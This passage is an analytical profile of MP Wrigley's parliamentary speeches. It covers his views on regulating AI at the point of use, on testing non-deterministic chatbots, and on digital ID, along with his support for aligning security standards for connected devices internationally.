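Wrigley set out his views on AI most fully on 10 December 2025, in a debate in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss subjects without voting on them. He began by agreeing that regulation is needed, according to the official Hansard record reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate*. But he questioned whether Parliament could regulate the technology itself when AI already powered every internet search, and compared doing so to regulating the wheel instead of the car.

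He then limited his argument to the AI available at the time, which "takes a question and gives us an answer". He said a future general AI would be "a whole new question", which he did not try to answer. His description of existing AI was a little narrow in December 2025, when AI agents could also carry out tasks such as writing and running software.

Wrigley argued that most of the harms other speakers had raised were not new. Someone could have faked a picture in the image editor PaintShop five years earlier, he said, but AI made it quicker and required less skill. He concluded that the law should deal with what people do with AI and the results. He also saw "huge value" in the technology and warned against regulating it "into insignificance".

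This reasoning is incomplete, because an old kind of harm can become a new problem when anyone can cause it in seconds. The law may therefore need to apply earlier, to the tool itself. The car analogy also only partly supports him, since regulators set safety standards for tyres as well as for finished cars. In the same debate, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds asked for compulsory tests of the most advanced AI models before their release. These tests would apply before anyone had decided how a model would be used.

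His last point drew on his work for app makers. Conventional testing feeds known data through a known process and checks for an expected result. Wrigley said this could not be relied on with AI, because AI is "non-deterministic" and may answer the same question differently each time. Someone testing a program that calculates benefit payments can enter an income, compare the answer with the correct amount, and expect the program to give the same answer tomorrow. A chatbot might get the same sum right 97 times in 100. The tester has to ask repeatedly and decide how many errors are tolerable, and whoever uses the chatbot has to add a check to catch the wrong answers. This is what Wrigley meant when he urged MPs to think about how AI fits into a process.

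The conclusion is sound, but his explanation was slightly wrong. He blamed pattern recognition, but a system that recognises patterns can give the same answer every time. Chatbots' answers vary mainly because developers build in some chance when the model picks each word. A harder problem for testers is that users can type anything, so no list of questions covers every case. AQuA's short checklist worked because apps tended to fail in the same few ways.

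The minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the first part of the speech. According to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety* (2025), he credited Wrigley by name with distinguishing the technology from its uses, and said the "vast majority" of AI should be regulated at the point of use. He said data protection, equality, competition and online safety law already applied. This was the government's existing approach, so his agreement does not show that Wrigley had changed it. Narayan gave no date for an AI bill and did not respond to the point about testing.

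Another Labour MP, Sarah Russell, raised a practical objection to relying on existing law. Russell, a specialist in equality law, knew of no British case about the kind of algorithmic bias she had described, and she doubted that the current rules would produce one. Regulating how AI is used only works if someone enforces the rules, and Wrigley did not discuss in his speech who would do so.

On 10 March 2026 he intervened in a debate on technology sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on, according to UK Parliament. The same day he thanked a minister for dropping plans to make digital ID compulsory, which had prompted many complaints from his constituents, according to Beyond The Vote's *Speeches by Wrigley*. The committee's June report called it "irresponsible" to introduce digital ID before the government had fixed its data security. *Burnham's First Week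 Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that Burnham scrapped the scheme in July.

### Shared standards for connected devices

Wrigley had drawn on his telecoms career more directly a month before the AI debate. On 4 November 2025 he spoke in a temporary committee on draft security rules for connected products, such as smart doorbells and baby monitors. Under the rules, the UK, Japan and Singapore would recognise one another's standards. A manufacturer that had met the standard in Singapore, for instance, would not have to prove it again in Britain.

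He welcomed the change and cited mobile phones as a precedent. Twenty years earlier, he said, people could not use British phones in the United States or American phones in Britain because the two countries had different standards. Closer alignment had since produced "a truly global industry", according to Parallel Parliament's *Draft Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2025). He argued that connected devices needed the same alignment, especially because they had to be secure, and said that several sets of standards and certificates meant "wasted effort and cost for everyone concerned".

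He had made the same argument for common app tests at UTI, but about companies instead of countries. His history is broadly right, but he dates the incompatibility a little late. European networks used a system called GSM, while several large American ones used incompatible systems. By 2005, some American networks also used GSM, and a British phone that supported their frequencies could connect. The rivalry also had some benefit, because CDMA, the technology behind one of the American systems, became the basis of the next generation of networks in Europe as well.

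Wrigley then asked the minister to consider aligning technical standards with the EU "at scale", and said that departing from agreed standards led to "commercial disaster". Alignment goes well beyond the mutual recognition rules he was welcoming, under which each country keeps its own standard and accepts products that meet the other's. Britain would adopt the same standard as the EU and, as a non-member, would have no vote when the EU changed it. Manufacturers would save more, but Parliament would have less control, a drawback he did not discuss.

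The request was Wrigley's own. The committee could not adopt it because committees of this kind consider a single set of draft rules and cannot amend them.
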